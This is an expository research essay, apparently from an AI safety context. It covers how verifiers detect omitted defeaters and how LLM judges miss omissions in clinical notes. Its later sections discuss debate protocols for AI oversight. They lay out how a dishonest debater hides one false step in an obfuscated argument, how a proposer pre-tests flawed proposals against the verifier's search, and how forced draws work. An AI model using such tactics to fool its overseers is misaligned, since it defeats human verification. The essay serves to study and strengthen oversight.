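|---|---|---|
| Receiver sees no card | 52% | 64% |
| Receiver chooses the card | 78% | 87% |
| Sender chooses the card | 77% | 83% |
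| Benchmark: always make the likelier guess | 56% | 66% |
| Benchmark: best equilibrium with one card | 81% | 89% |

Seeing one card helped receivers a great deal. Whether the sender or the receiver chose the card made no statistically significant difference to receivers' earnings, although it affected what they saw. In the version with a threshold of 11, senders who claimed a good hand showed their higher card 96% of the time. Receivers who could choose checked the card claimed to be higher 65% of the time, and 30% of their checks exposed a lie.

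Checking did not make senders noticeably more honest about bad hands. With the threshold at 11, senders admitted to a bad hand 12% of the time when the receiver saw no card, 19% when the receiver chose the card and 20% when the sender chose it. These differences were not statistically significant. We would expect checking to deter few lies here, because lying carried almost no extra penalty. A sender caught lying usually lost the round, but one who admitted to a bad hand almost always lost it too.

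In an earlier version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) calculated how well different checking rules would have done against the claims senders made. Checking a card at random, and accepting if the sender had claimed a good hand and told the truth about that card, would have been right 79% of the time. Always checking the higher claim, and also requiring that card to be at least 7 before accepting, would have been right 85% of the time, almost as good as the best possible response. The higher claim was more likely to be false, so these receivers would have done better to check it than to pick a card at random.

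### Why a sample of claims cannot contain an omission

All these verifiers know what there is to check. The firm knows the job needs mathematics and coding, the buyer knows the product has four attributes, and the students knew there were two cards. But the verifier of subroutine B can draw only from the two reasons and 1,000 tests that the proposer supplied. The failure on simultaneous requests is not among them, so the verifier cannot draw it, however many checks it makes.

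A penalty for false claims, however large, doesn't help either, because pF is zero for every F when p is zero. A proposer that expects spot checks therefore has a reason to replace its false statements with omissions.

To catch an omission, the verifier has to draw from a sampling frame (the list that a spot check samples from) that the proposer did not write. The raw log of requests to subroutine A is one possibility. Suppose the last month of the log is divided into one-second windows, and in one window out of every 1,000, two requests arrived at the same moment. The verifier picks windows at random and replays them through B. With 100 windows, it has about a 10% chance of including a simultaneous pair, and with 3,000 windows about 95%. The verifier doesn't have to think of simultaneous requests beforehand, as long as it notices that B has given a wrong answer.

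Whether a spot check catches the failure also depends on the unit the verifier samples. If it sent single requests from the log to B one at a time, it could replay the entire month without seeing the failure, because the failure depends on two requests arriving together.

The verifier could also sample from a required list of considerations. Suppose the proposer must answer 200 questions about any replacement subroutine, one of which is whether it handles simultaneous requests. A proposer that knows the subroutine fails on simultaneous requests must then admit it, leave a visible blank or write a false answer. The verifier can draw a false answer like any other false claim. If it checks 20 of the 200 answers at random, it has a 10% chance of drawing the false one, and a penalty of nine times the gain would then deter the lie. If the proposer never tested simultaneous requests, it can say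 so, and the verifier then knows to test them.

Neither frame works if the proposer controls it, because the proposer can leave the busy hours out of the log or the awkward question out of the list. An independent frame may also have gaps. If last month was unusually quiet, the log may contain no simultaneous requests.

A spot check can't catch a consideration that is missing from the list it samples. Suppose the list covers only 120 of the 200 considerations that might matter, and each of the 200 is equally likely to be the decisive one. A verifier that checks a random tenth of the list has a 6% chance of finding the decisive consideration, and one that checks the whole list has a 60% chance. Raising the chance above 60% requires finding some of the 80 missing considerations.

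## Can the verifier search for omitted defeaters itself?

The verifier can itself search for considerations that nobody has listed. It could read old incident reports about subroutine A, talk to the engineers who maintain it, or ask a language model how B might fail. The proposer doesn't choose where the verifier looks. But searching is a different task from checking, because the verifier has to think of a problem before it can raise it. It can challenge the claim that B passed 1,000 tests just by reading the claim and rerunning the tests, whereas to object that B might fail on simultaneous requests, it must first think of that possibility.

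### Why review cannot certify that nothing is missing

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this difference precise in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They imagine a reviewer with a list that should contain every member of some set, such as every acceptable answer to an exam question. The reviewer can ask a perfect judge whether any candidate it names belongs to the set, so it can expose a wrong entry by asking about it.

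A missing entry is harder to rule out. Suppose the reviewer has time to ask the judge about only some of the candidates that are not on the list, and doesn't know how many members the set has. Then two possible sets could agree on every candidate the reviewer asked about and differ on one it didn't. The judge would give the same answers for both sets, so the reviewer can't certify that the list is complete.

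In our example, the proposer mentioned two of 200 considerations. A verifier that checks 197 of the other 198 and finds nothing wrong still can't rule out that the last one is the failure on simultaneous requests. This assumes the verifier has a list of all 200. Without one, it also can't tell how many considerations it has left to check.

This argument is only about certainty. It applies to people as much as to machines, and it doesn't show that a reviewer will fail to notice an omission. An experienced engineer might ask about simultaneous requests within a minute. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, and point out that a reviewer who knows the size of the set can tell that a list is too short but must still find what is missing. If a bug tracker shows one open fault in B and the proposer has mentioned none, the verifier has reason to keep looking.

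### Judging one answer and listing them all

Experiments can measure how often reviewers notice an omission. Chen and colleagues first compared how well language models judge candidates with how well they list them. In one task, a model saw 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either said whether each word met the rule or listed all the words that did. A second task used whole numbers and rules such as "is prime".

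The table gives F1 scores for the smallest and largest of four Qwen2.5 models. F1 combines the share of chosen items that are right with the share of right items that the model chose. A perfect score is 1.

| Task and model | Judging each candidate | Listing the right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Words, 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Words, 72 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Numbers, 3 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.66 |
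| Numbers, 72 billion parameters | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The gap comes largely from having to produce the whole list in one go, not from having to think of candidates, since the models were shown every candidate in both conditions. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason before answering, its score for listing words rose from 0.67 to 0.98, about the same as its score for judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.88 to 0.96. It also helped to ask for the rule as a short program and run that on the words. Even the smallest Qwen model then scored 0.999.

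Both solutions need a rule that picks out the members of the set, such as "contains a double letter". "Would make B a bad replacement for A" is not such a rule, because no short program can test every fact about B to see whether it matters.

Another experiment is closer to our problem. The Qwen models judged whether programs were correct with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90. When the same models wrote tests from a description of what a program should do, their tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The tests often contained wrong expected outputs or checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. Reasoning narrowed the gap between judging and test-writing for Opus 4.8 but didn't close it, and it didn't help GPT-5.1. A verifier that relied on such tests would reject most good subroutines.

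Chen and colleagues repaired the tests by replacing each wrong expected output with the output of a program known to be correct. For one of the Qwen models, this raised the share of usable test suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs. So the model had chosen inputs that expose wrong programs but miscalculated the correct outputs.

The verifier can search for faults in B by using subroutine A in place of the correct program. It can ask a model for difficult inputs, run A and B on each, and investigate every difference. This would find B's failure on simultaneous requests if the model suggested sending two requests at once and A handled them properly.

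### Planted errors and planted gaps

Chen and colleagues also tested models as reviewers. They took 240 lists of synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words. They gave the reviewer the complete version of each list, a version with two wrong words added, and a version with two correct words removed. The reviewer could propose words to add or remove.

| Reviewer | Planted wrong words removed | Missing words restored | Needless additions per complete list |
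|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models were six to seven times better at detecting a planted word than a missing one. The largest model was only 2.3 times better, but it also added more than five words to lists that needed none. A reviewer that raises enough objections will sometimes raise the right one, so its successes mean little until we allow for its false alarms.

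On the word lists with simple rules, where all 15 candidates were visible, GPT-5.1 detected 94% of planted errors and 64% of omissions. But it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct lists and additions to 54% of them. Its detection rate therefore exceeded its false-alarm rate by 30 points for planted errors and 9 points for omissions, and the difference for omissions was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

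The reviewers in these experiments worked alone and without hints. Chen and colleagues note that the ratio might shrink if a reviewer had a checklist of categories, knew how many entries to expect, or could consult other models. They also had a model try to repair its own lists by generating ten, pooling them and judging each entry, but this was no better overall than a single list.

A review process that mostly deletes entries can therefore make a list look better while leaving its omissions in place. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in 43,227 school test questions, where an automatic evaluator attributed 316 answer-key errors to omission and only 33 to wrong entries. That ratio is a rough guide at best, because the evaluator repeated its "fail" verdicts on this type of question only a quarter of the time.

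### Missing facts in clinical notes

In medicine, a missing fact can matter as much as a wrong one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied software that drafts doctors' notes from consultations. Companies often use a second language model to judge these notes against the transcript, which raises the question of whether that model would detect an omission such as a missing allergy.

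Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a checked note and a copy with one fact missing or one statement added or altered. They tried eight judge designs, which varied in whether the judge checked for completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. They measured how often a judge rated the flawed note below its partner, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

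The task is harder still in real use, where the judge has no correct copy for comparison. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference small enough to be noise. Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and optimising the prompt with software did not produce a usable detector. In a smaller test with a different family of models, one design did somewhat better on single notes but was still much worse at detecting omissions than errors.

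Replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with many closed ones helped. A model first read the transcript without seeing the note and listed the clinically important facts. A second step removed unsupported and duplicate facts and graded the rest by importance. The judge then looked for each fact in the note, and the system flagged the note if any critical fact was absent. A version that used less compute prompted one model to list the facts and check them, and gave it enough room to reason.

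| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the scored designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt for listing and checking | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both the single prompt and the version with separate steps missed most of the omissions. The single prompt gave only a score. The version with separate steps cost about ten times as much per note, but it named the missing fact, which a reader could then look up.

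Access to the list of facts accounted for only about a third of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave the original judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A version that returned a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79. How the system combined these verdicts also mattered. Notes with an omission still contained about 93% of the facts on average, compared with 95% for complete notes, so an average score hardly moved when one fact was missing. For subroutine B, this suggests that the verifier should check whether any single consideration is decisive instead of scoring how well the proposal covers them all.

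The method caught almost no omissions when a second mention of the omitted fact survived elsewhere in the note. The version with separate steps was also worse than the eight ordinary designs at detecting added or altered content, because an invention doesn't reduce the number of true facts in a note. That version therefore needs a separate check for false statements. The single prompt didn't have this weakness and scored 0.98 on such content. The settings didn't carry over to real notes from commercial products, where the version with separate steps flagged 52% of notes with a confirmed omission but also 22% of notes that reviewers had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44% respectively, and 32% and 5% after Fox and colleagues reset its threshold.

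Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, where the team builds commercial evaluation tools, and the paper recommends a method the team designed. Fox was also the physician who reviewed ten cases in which the new method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. He sided with the new method in all ten, without knowing which method had given which verdict. The team has released the benchmark, the prompts and the verdicts on it, so others can repeat the main comparison.

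### Do people have the same weakness?

Fox and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, but they cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on false statements. The task and material were different, so the study doesn't show that physicians would outperform the models on clinical notes. It does suggest that people may miss both kinds of error about equally often.

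*AbsenceBench* (2025), by Fu and colleagues, offers a possible explanation for the models' weakness. It tested language models on simpler omissions by showing them an original document beside an edited copy. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, the models' F1 scores were between 86% and 99.5% for finding insertions, but fell by an average of 56.9% for deletions. Fu and colleagues suggested that the attention mechanism, which relates parts of a text to one another, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Putting a marker in each gap recovered much of the loss.

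A verifier can't use that repair because it doesn't know where the gaps are. It also wouldn't need a language model for the task in *AbsenceBench*, since an ordinary file-comparison program finds every deletion when given both versions. Omitted defeaters are harder to find because the verifier usually has no original that contains them.

A verifier must also decide what to count as an omission. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested how language models answer medical questions, including ones where an overcautious reply leaves a patient without necessary advice. Two AI systems scored the answers. A detailed evaluation found that an omission could cause harm in 551 cases, but the main judge found no such harm in 477 of them (86.6%). Gringras attributes this to the main judge's scoring instructions. Two physicians who used the same instructions agreed with the judge about as closely as they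 did with each other, or more closely, so replacing the judge with a person would not have solved the problem.

### What the source has to contain

The method for clinical notes turns a search into a series of checks, which is possible because the transcript contains whatever was said in the consultation that the note should record. A verifier of subroutine B could try the same with the documents about A. It could have a model read the incident reports and design notes without seeing the proposal, list every demand users have placed on A, and then look for evidence that B meets each one.

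This would work if an old report said that A once crashed when two requests arrived together, but the list won't include simultaneous requests if no document mentions them. The source limits this method just as the sampling frame limits a spot check. The verifier therefore needs a way to come up with doubts that nobody has written down.

### How safety engineers look for defeaters

Engineers who build aircraft systems or nuclear plants face a similar problem. They often have to present an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company that wants approval usually writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor reviews it.

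Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed a method for this called eliminative argumentation. Instead of only collecting evidence for a claim, engineers list reasons to doubt it and try to eliminate them one at a time. The method looks for doubts in three places: the claim, the evidence, and the step from the evidence to the claim. For the argument that B is reliable because it passed 1,000 tests, this gives three questions:

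- Is there any situation in which B fails?
- Could the test results be wrong?
- Could B pass all these tests and still be unreliable?

The last question is the most useful here because it makes the verifier look for what the tests left out. If the verifier notices that every test sent one request at a time, it is close to finding the defeater, even though no document mentions it.

The method expresses confidence as a pair of numbers. If engineers have identified five doubts and eliminated three, they write 3|5. The second number counts only the doubts they have thought of, so the pair is a good record of what they considered but can't measure what they overlooked. A careless reviewer who thinks of two doubts and eliminates both can report 2|2, while a careful one who thinks of 20 and eliminates 18 reports 18|20.

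Under Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0*, engineers should be confident that no credible new information would change their conclusion. They should actively look for defeaters, partly to counter the tendency to notice only supporting evidence. They record each defeater, how they resolved it, and any remaining doubts. This record helps an assessor, but if the company seeking approval does all the searching, the assessor still depends on that company's selection of defeaters. The assessor has to search for defeaters too to get an independent check.

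Language models can help by suggesting defeaters. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar and colleagues asked models to propose defeaters for the claims in an assurance case, leaving safety analysts to judge the suggestions. In initial tests on two systems, the models found defeaters that experts had already identified and some plausible ones that they hadn't. This division of labour is sensible because a suggestion can be worth considering even if it turns out to be wrong. It is less clear how many defeaters the models missed, because researchers can only count misses among the defeaters they already know.

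### What a failed search tells the verifier

Suppose the verifier searches for a defeater and finds none. How much safer is B? The answer depends on r, the probability that there was a defeater before the search, and s, the probability that the search would find one if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that a defeater remains is

r(1 − s) / (1 − rs).

If 30 of 100 proposals have a defeater, a search that finds 80% of defeaters exposes 24 and leaves six among the 76 proposals that pass, or about 8%. A search that finds only 20% exposes six and leaves 24 among the 94 that pass, or about 26%. A verifier learns very little when this weaker search finds nothing, because the chance that the proposal has a defeater falls only from 30% to about 26%.

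| Chance of finding a defeater | Risk after a failed search, if it was 10% | If it was 30% | If it was 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 26% | 55% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 43% |
| 80% | 2% | 8% | 23% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2% | 7% |

We can apply the same reasoning to clinical notes, this time allowing for false alarms. Suppose 30% of notes have an omission and the method with separate steps performs as it did on the benchmark. The chance that a note has an omission rises from 30% to about 80% if the method flags it, but falls only to 25% if it doesn't. The search is therefore worth running to find omissions, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a note is complete.

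### Why the verifier will overestimate its search

The verifier needs an estimate of s, and most ways of getting one will produce an estimate that is too optimistic. It could plant defeaters in some proposals and count how many the search finds. But someone has to think of a defeater before planting it, so the test measures how well the search finds the kinds of defeaters that people think of.

The estimate will be even worse if the proposer chose the case. As with an opponent whose misses the proposer can predict, the search's success rate on ordinary proposals is a poor guide to its success on proposals selected to get past it. Suppose the verifier's search finds 80% of defeaters in ordinary proposals. If a dishonest proposer tests its flawed proposals against a copy of this search and submits only those that pass, s is zero for those proposals. If half of the flawed proposals come from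 such a proposer and the rest are ordinary, s is 40% overall. With r at 30%, the risk is then about 20% when the search finds nothing, but a verifier that assumes s is 80% will put it at 8%.

An honest proposer can also make the verifier's search less informative. Suppose 30 of 100 proposals have a defeater, and the proposer runs the same search before submitting them and fixes every fault it finds, leaving six with a defeater. The verifier's search then finds nothing, because those six are the ones the search misses. The risk is as low as 6% only because the proposer has already fixed the other 24. Whether or not the proposer is honest, the verifier learns nothing from repeating a search the proposer has already used.

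Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, avoid the problem by restricting what counts as evidence. In their model, a person questions a language model about a claim and accepts the claim after enough checks pass. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the language model answers. For example, if a conference schedule must meet 50 requirements, checking one at random exposes a faulty schedule at least one time in 50, even if the language model tries to hide the fault. Other questions can guide the person towards useful checks, but their answers don't count in the claim's favour.

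A search for unknown defeaters can't meet this standard, because nobody can say in advance how likely an engineer is to think of simultaneous requests. A verifier that followed the rule strictly would act on any defeater it found but give no credit for a search that found nothing. The rule is too severe for most decisions, since a long search by several experts that finds nothing is surely some evidence that there is no defeater. But it is reasonable when the proposer may have prepared for the search.

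### When to stop looking

If the verifier has an estimate of s, it can compare the value of another search with the effort it takes. Suppose adopting B gains 500 points if B is sound and loses 1,000 if it has a defeater, while keeping A gains nothing. The risk of a defeater is 30%, so adopting B without searching gains 50 points on average. Each search takes effort worth 18 points and has a 20% chance of finding a defeater if there is one.

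The first search finds a defeater 6% of the time and saves 1,000 points when it does, so it is worth 60 points. If it fails, the risk that a defeater remains falls to 26%, and a second search is worth 51 points. If the searches keep failing, the next five are worth 43, 36, 30, 25 and 20 points, and an eighth would be worth about 16. The verifier should therefore stop after seven failed searches and adopt B, with about an 8% risk that a defeater remains. If a mistake would be more serious, the verifier should search for longer, or keep A if it can't bring the risk low enough.

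More searching also creates more chances to reject a good proposal. Zhang and colleagues show this for their own checks, where a true claim must pass every round and a person may make a mistake in any of them. If each search has a 5% chance of raising a false objection to a sound subroutine, ten independent searches will raise at least one about 40% of the time. False objections matter less when the verifier can test them. If somebody wrongly suspects that B fails on simultaneous requests, sending two at once will show that it doesn't.

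The calculation of seven searches assumes that each one has an independent chance of success. Searches aren't independent when the same model is asked the same question seven times. In the self-repair experiment by Chen and colleagues, a single list from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model contained about 40% of the right answers. Ten such lists would together have contained more than 99% if they had missed answers independently, but the ten lists in the experiment contained 52%.

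If all seven searches overlook the same things, the last six add nothing and the risk is still 26%, although the verifier estimates it at 8%. The verifier should therefore search differently after a failed search. Someone who maintains A, a model reading incident reports and a program sending random combinations of requests are likely to miss different faults. The program could discover the failure on simultaneous requests before anyone thought of it.

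## Why can a flawed argument survive an honest opponent?

A verifier that searches for defeaters is limited by its own ability, so it may be better to leave the search to a capable opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed doing this with two AI systems. Each system answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an honest debater should beat an equally capable dishonest one, and training both to win should make them honest. Irving and colleagues said that experiments would have to show where the premise holds, and two of the three later worked on debates in which it seemed to fail.

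### How a debate narrows a dispute

In the first example in "AI safety via debate", Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply addresses the last one, and a debater who switches to a new line of argument loses. The judge hears only four statements, but each debater chose theirs knowing that the other would exploit any weakness.

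Debate can narrow much larger disputes in the same way. Suppose the proposer claims that there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. The judge has time to check whether one number is prime, but not 1,024 of them. So the proposer must say how many primes are in each half of the range. It gives 97 for the lower half, which is right, and 76 for the upper half, which has 75. The opponent challenges the upper half, and the proposer must split that too. After ten halvings, they are arguing about a single number, such as 1,001, which the proposer says is prime. The judge finds that 1,001 is 7 × 143, and the proposer loses.

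Irving and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. They modelled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This judge can settle the problems in a class called NP if a lone proposer gives it a solution to check. If two debaters play perfectly over a polynomial number of turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE contains far more problems than NP.

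The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, the opponent must know the correct count for each half. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes up to 2^n, which is about a thousand steps when n is 20 and about 10^45 when n is 300. An opponent that can't do the count doesn't know which half to challenge. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

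### Physics debates before lay judges

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-experts can get correct answers from experts. People who knew some physics debated tricky problems, such as what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges were online workers who had answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but at least one easy physics question incorrectly.

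When debaters could write whatever they liked, dishonest ones dodged criticism. The team therefore divided each debate into rounds. Both debaters stated claims supporting their answers and could object to each other's. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round won the debate. A debater that wanted to choose the disputed claim had to give up a small part of its score. Beth Barnes explained to the podcast host Daniel Filan that an honest debater that knows where the mistake is will regain these points when the debate reaches it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument will keep giving up points without finding a mistake.

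These rules work only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard for either side to locate. In their recipe, the debater starts with the answer it has to defend and picks a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must also help support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends the sub-claim in the same way, and so on, until it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support its answer easily.

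Irving and others had warned years earlier that perfect play might require impossible amounts of computation. The new finding was that people could create such situations in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano thought they could do so for every physics question they had studied. But Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly demonstrated this by experiment. They had written several such arguments and judged by eye that the method worked, but hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. It was therefore uncertain how often the problem would arise in practice.

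### Hiding one false step

Barnes and Christiano also gave a version in formal logic. Let F be a false claim, for instance that subroutine B handles every pattern of requests correctly. The proposer picks a statement P that has a 50% chance of being true and that neither side can settle. It then claims that P is true, and that if P is true, then F is true. Because F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false.

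The proposer now defends each of them with two more claims, using new unsettled statements Q and R:

1. If Q, then P.
2. If claim 1 is true, then P.
3. If R, then "if P, then F".
4. If claim 3 is true, then "if P, then F".

The first two claims together imply P, and the last two imply "if P, then F", so all four together imply F. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. This determines which of the four is false:

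| P | Q or R | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | Q is true | 1 |
| False | Q is false | 2 |
| True | R is true | 3 |
| True | R is false | 4 |

If P, Q and R are independent, each claim has a 25% chance of being the false one. The proposer can split all four claims the same way to get eight, only one of which is false. After ten rounds of splitting, counting the first, there are 1,024 claims. The opponent can be certain that one is false without having any idea which.

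### Winning one debate in a thousand

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple model of the problem. A proposer splits a claim into q sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can do better than guessing which one. If an honest opponent can challenge one sub-claim per debate, it exposes the false one with probability 1/q, so with 1,000 sub-claims it wins one debate in a thousand on average.

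In this model, the opponent is no more useful than a spot check for one false claim among 1,000, and a failed challenge barely changes the risk of a flaw. The opponent may already be as capable and motivated as the proposer, so making them more equal doesn't help.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a verifier can trust an argument only if random challenges would be likely to expose a flaw. This could be the case when the argument is short, or when its conclusion would be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate this with a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 66 meet this standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of them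 at random exposes an error about a quarter of the time. But if the proposer says that 50 papers meet the standard, one bad paper would overturn the result, and a random check may have only a 2% chance of finding it. The second argument has high sensitivity, because its conclusion depends on each of the 50 sub-claims being right.

A verifier could avoid guessing by having someone check every step, but Barnes and Christiano pointed out that if this is feasible, the debaters can write out their whole arguments for checking, and the debate adds little. They estimated that with debaters limited to polynomial time, the verifier can trust only answers in the class MA, instead of all of PSPACE. Roughly, MA covers answers with a proof short enough to write out in full and check with the help of random choices.

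### "There is a flaw somewhere"

If an honest opponent can't find the flaw in an argument, telling the verifier that there is one isn't enough. Barnes and Christiano explain why with the example of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, picks some number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, and can prove that the test is reliable. But it can't tell which of the two claims is false, because being able to do so for any X would let it find the factors.

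The honest debater can only say that its own proof is right, so one of the dishonest debater's claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater can reply that a step in that proof must be wrong, though it doesn't know which. A verifier can settle this dispute because the proof about the test is short enough to check. If the honest argument were also very long, the verifier would see two complicated arguments, each with an opponent who says it contains a flaw but can't point to it.

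Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish the dishonest arguments from honest ones. The dishonest arguments are long, and one error can ruin them, but the same is often true of honest arguments. Two honest physics arguments had about 30 parts each when the team had written out less than half of each. If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct is 37%. The verifier also can't require debaters to give their real reasons for believing something, because an expert may rely on intuitions that took years to develop and have to construct a much longer argument for a lay judge.

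The honest debater could also argue that its opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This would be a good argument if the judge had reason to believe it, but the debater's reason may be an intuition too. Barnes told Filan that some arguments about mechanics looked suspicious to her because a simpler approach using energy usually exists, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

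If the verifier rejects an argument whenever an opponent says there is a flaw somewhere, any opponent can defeat every long sound argument with one sentence. But if it ignores such remarks, long flawed arguments will usually pass.

### Objections that nobody can settle

An opponent can use obfuscated arguments too. Suppose B is sound, but the opponent gives a 1,000-step argument that B will eventually corrupt the data, with one false step that nobody can find. The honest proposer can then say only that the argument has a flaw somewhere. A short argument can also work. The opponent could claim that B will fail under some combination of hardware and traffic, when there are too many combinations to test.

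The verifier needs a default rule for disputes like these:

| Default | Effect on sound proposals | Effect on flawed proposals | How a dishonest party can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | They pass | They pass | Propose something bad with a long argument |
| Reject | They fail | They fail | Object to every good proposal |
| Abstain | No decision | No decision | Prolong any dispute it would lose |

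Suppose, as before, that adopting B gains 500 points if B is sound and loses 1,000 if it isn't, while keeping A gains nothing. Accepting by default is then worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of the disputed proposals are sound. But the default affects this share, because dishonest proposers have a reason to submit more unsettled proposals if they know the verifier accepts them. Rejecting by default removes this reason and encourages honest proposers to look for arguments that are short or robust, but the verifier loses any good proposal that has no such argument.

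Rejection is also cautious only when the alternative is safe. If A has a security hole that B would close, rejecting B over an unsettled objection leaves the hole open. When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting one means accepting the other, so a verifier that rejects the claim that a number is prime accepts that it isn't.

Abstention avoids this by leaving the question open. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting that a question is too hard, but only if the debater can defend that claim against its opponent. Without that condition, a debater could plead ignorance on every question. They thought developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but might not notice when a debater should have done so and didn't.

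Even with such a rule, a dishonest debater may be satisfied with a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a procedure that always ends in a draw is useless. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a debater can force a draw with obfuscated arguments.

A draw is still usually less harmful than accepting a bad proposal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their later protocol to reject arguments that are too sensitive, because the protocol can't tell which of them are true. Buhl and colleagues say this protocol returns no answer in these cases. The two descriptions are compatible if the verifier treats a rejected argument's claim as unproven rather than false.

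### What cross-examination fixes

The OpenAI team had found ways to stop several other dishonest tactics. The best known is cross-examination, which prevents a debater from changing what it meant. Suppose the proposer claims that B handles normal traffic, and that any subroutine that handles normal traffic is safe to adopt. The proposer can answer an attack on the first claim by saying that simultaneous requests aren't normal traffic, and an attack on the second by saying that they are. A judge who sees only one branch of the debate won't notice the inconsistency.

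To prevent this, the system saves a copy of the proposer when it makes the claims. The opponent can later ask the copy whether normal traffic includes simultaneous requests. The copy isn't told which claim the opponent has attacked, so it can't adjust its answer to protect that claim. If it answers at random, the opponent can ask several times and show that the answers conflict. If it consistently uses one meaning, the opponent can attack whichever claim is false under that meaning.

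If debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater making an obfuscated argument can define every term and answer every question consistently, and when asked which step is wrong, it can truthfully say it doesn't know.

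Another of the team's fixes scores debaters on the accuracy of the probabilities they state, instead of just counting wins. This discourages a debater from claiming 99.99% confidence when 98% is justified. It also lets an honest opponent say that each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of being false. But the judge would then have to distinguish 99.9% confidence from 100% on a physics question it barely understands. In the team's own examples, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

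### Defeaters that are easy to state but hard to find

One of the fixes does help with omission. An opponent that can challenge only the proposer's stated claims has nothing to attack if all of those claims are true. The team therefore let debaters also dispute which answer is better, given everything said in that round. An opponent that knows about the failure on simultaneous requests can then explain it in one sentence.

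But the opponent has to know about the failure first. Suppose instead that B fails on just one of 2^128 possible request codes. An opponent could still state the defeater in one sentence by giving the code, and the verifier could confirm it with a single request. But trying every code at a rate of a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Unless something in the program reveals the code, an honest opponent will omit this defeater because the opponent can't find it. Similarly, anyone could check the factors of RSA-2048 with one multiplication if somebody found them.

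An honest opponent can win without finding the flaw if it has separate evidence against the conclusion and the verifier can check that evidence. If the log of a trial shows that B corrupted a record, that is a reason to reject B even if nobody knows which request caused the damage. Similarly, a test can show that RSA-2048 isn't prime without finding a factor.

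## Which debate rules limit obfuscated arguments, and what do they require?

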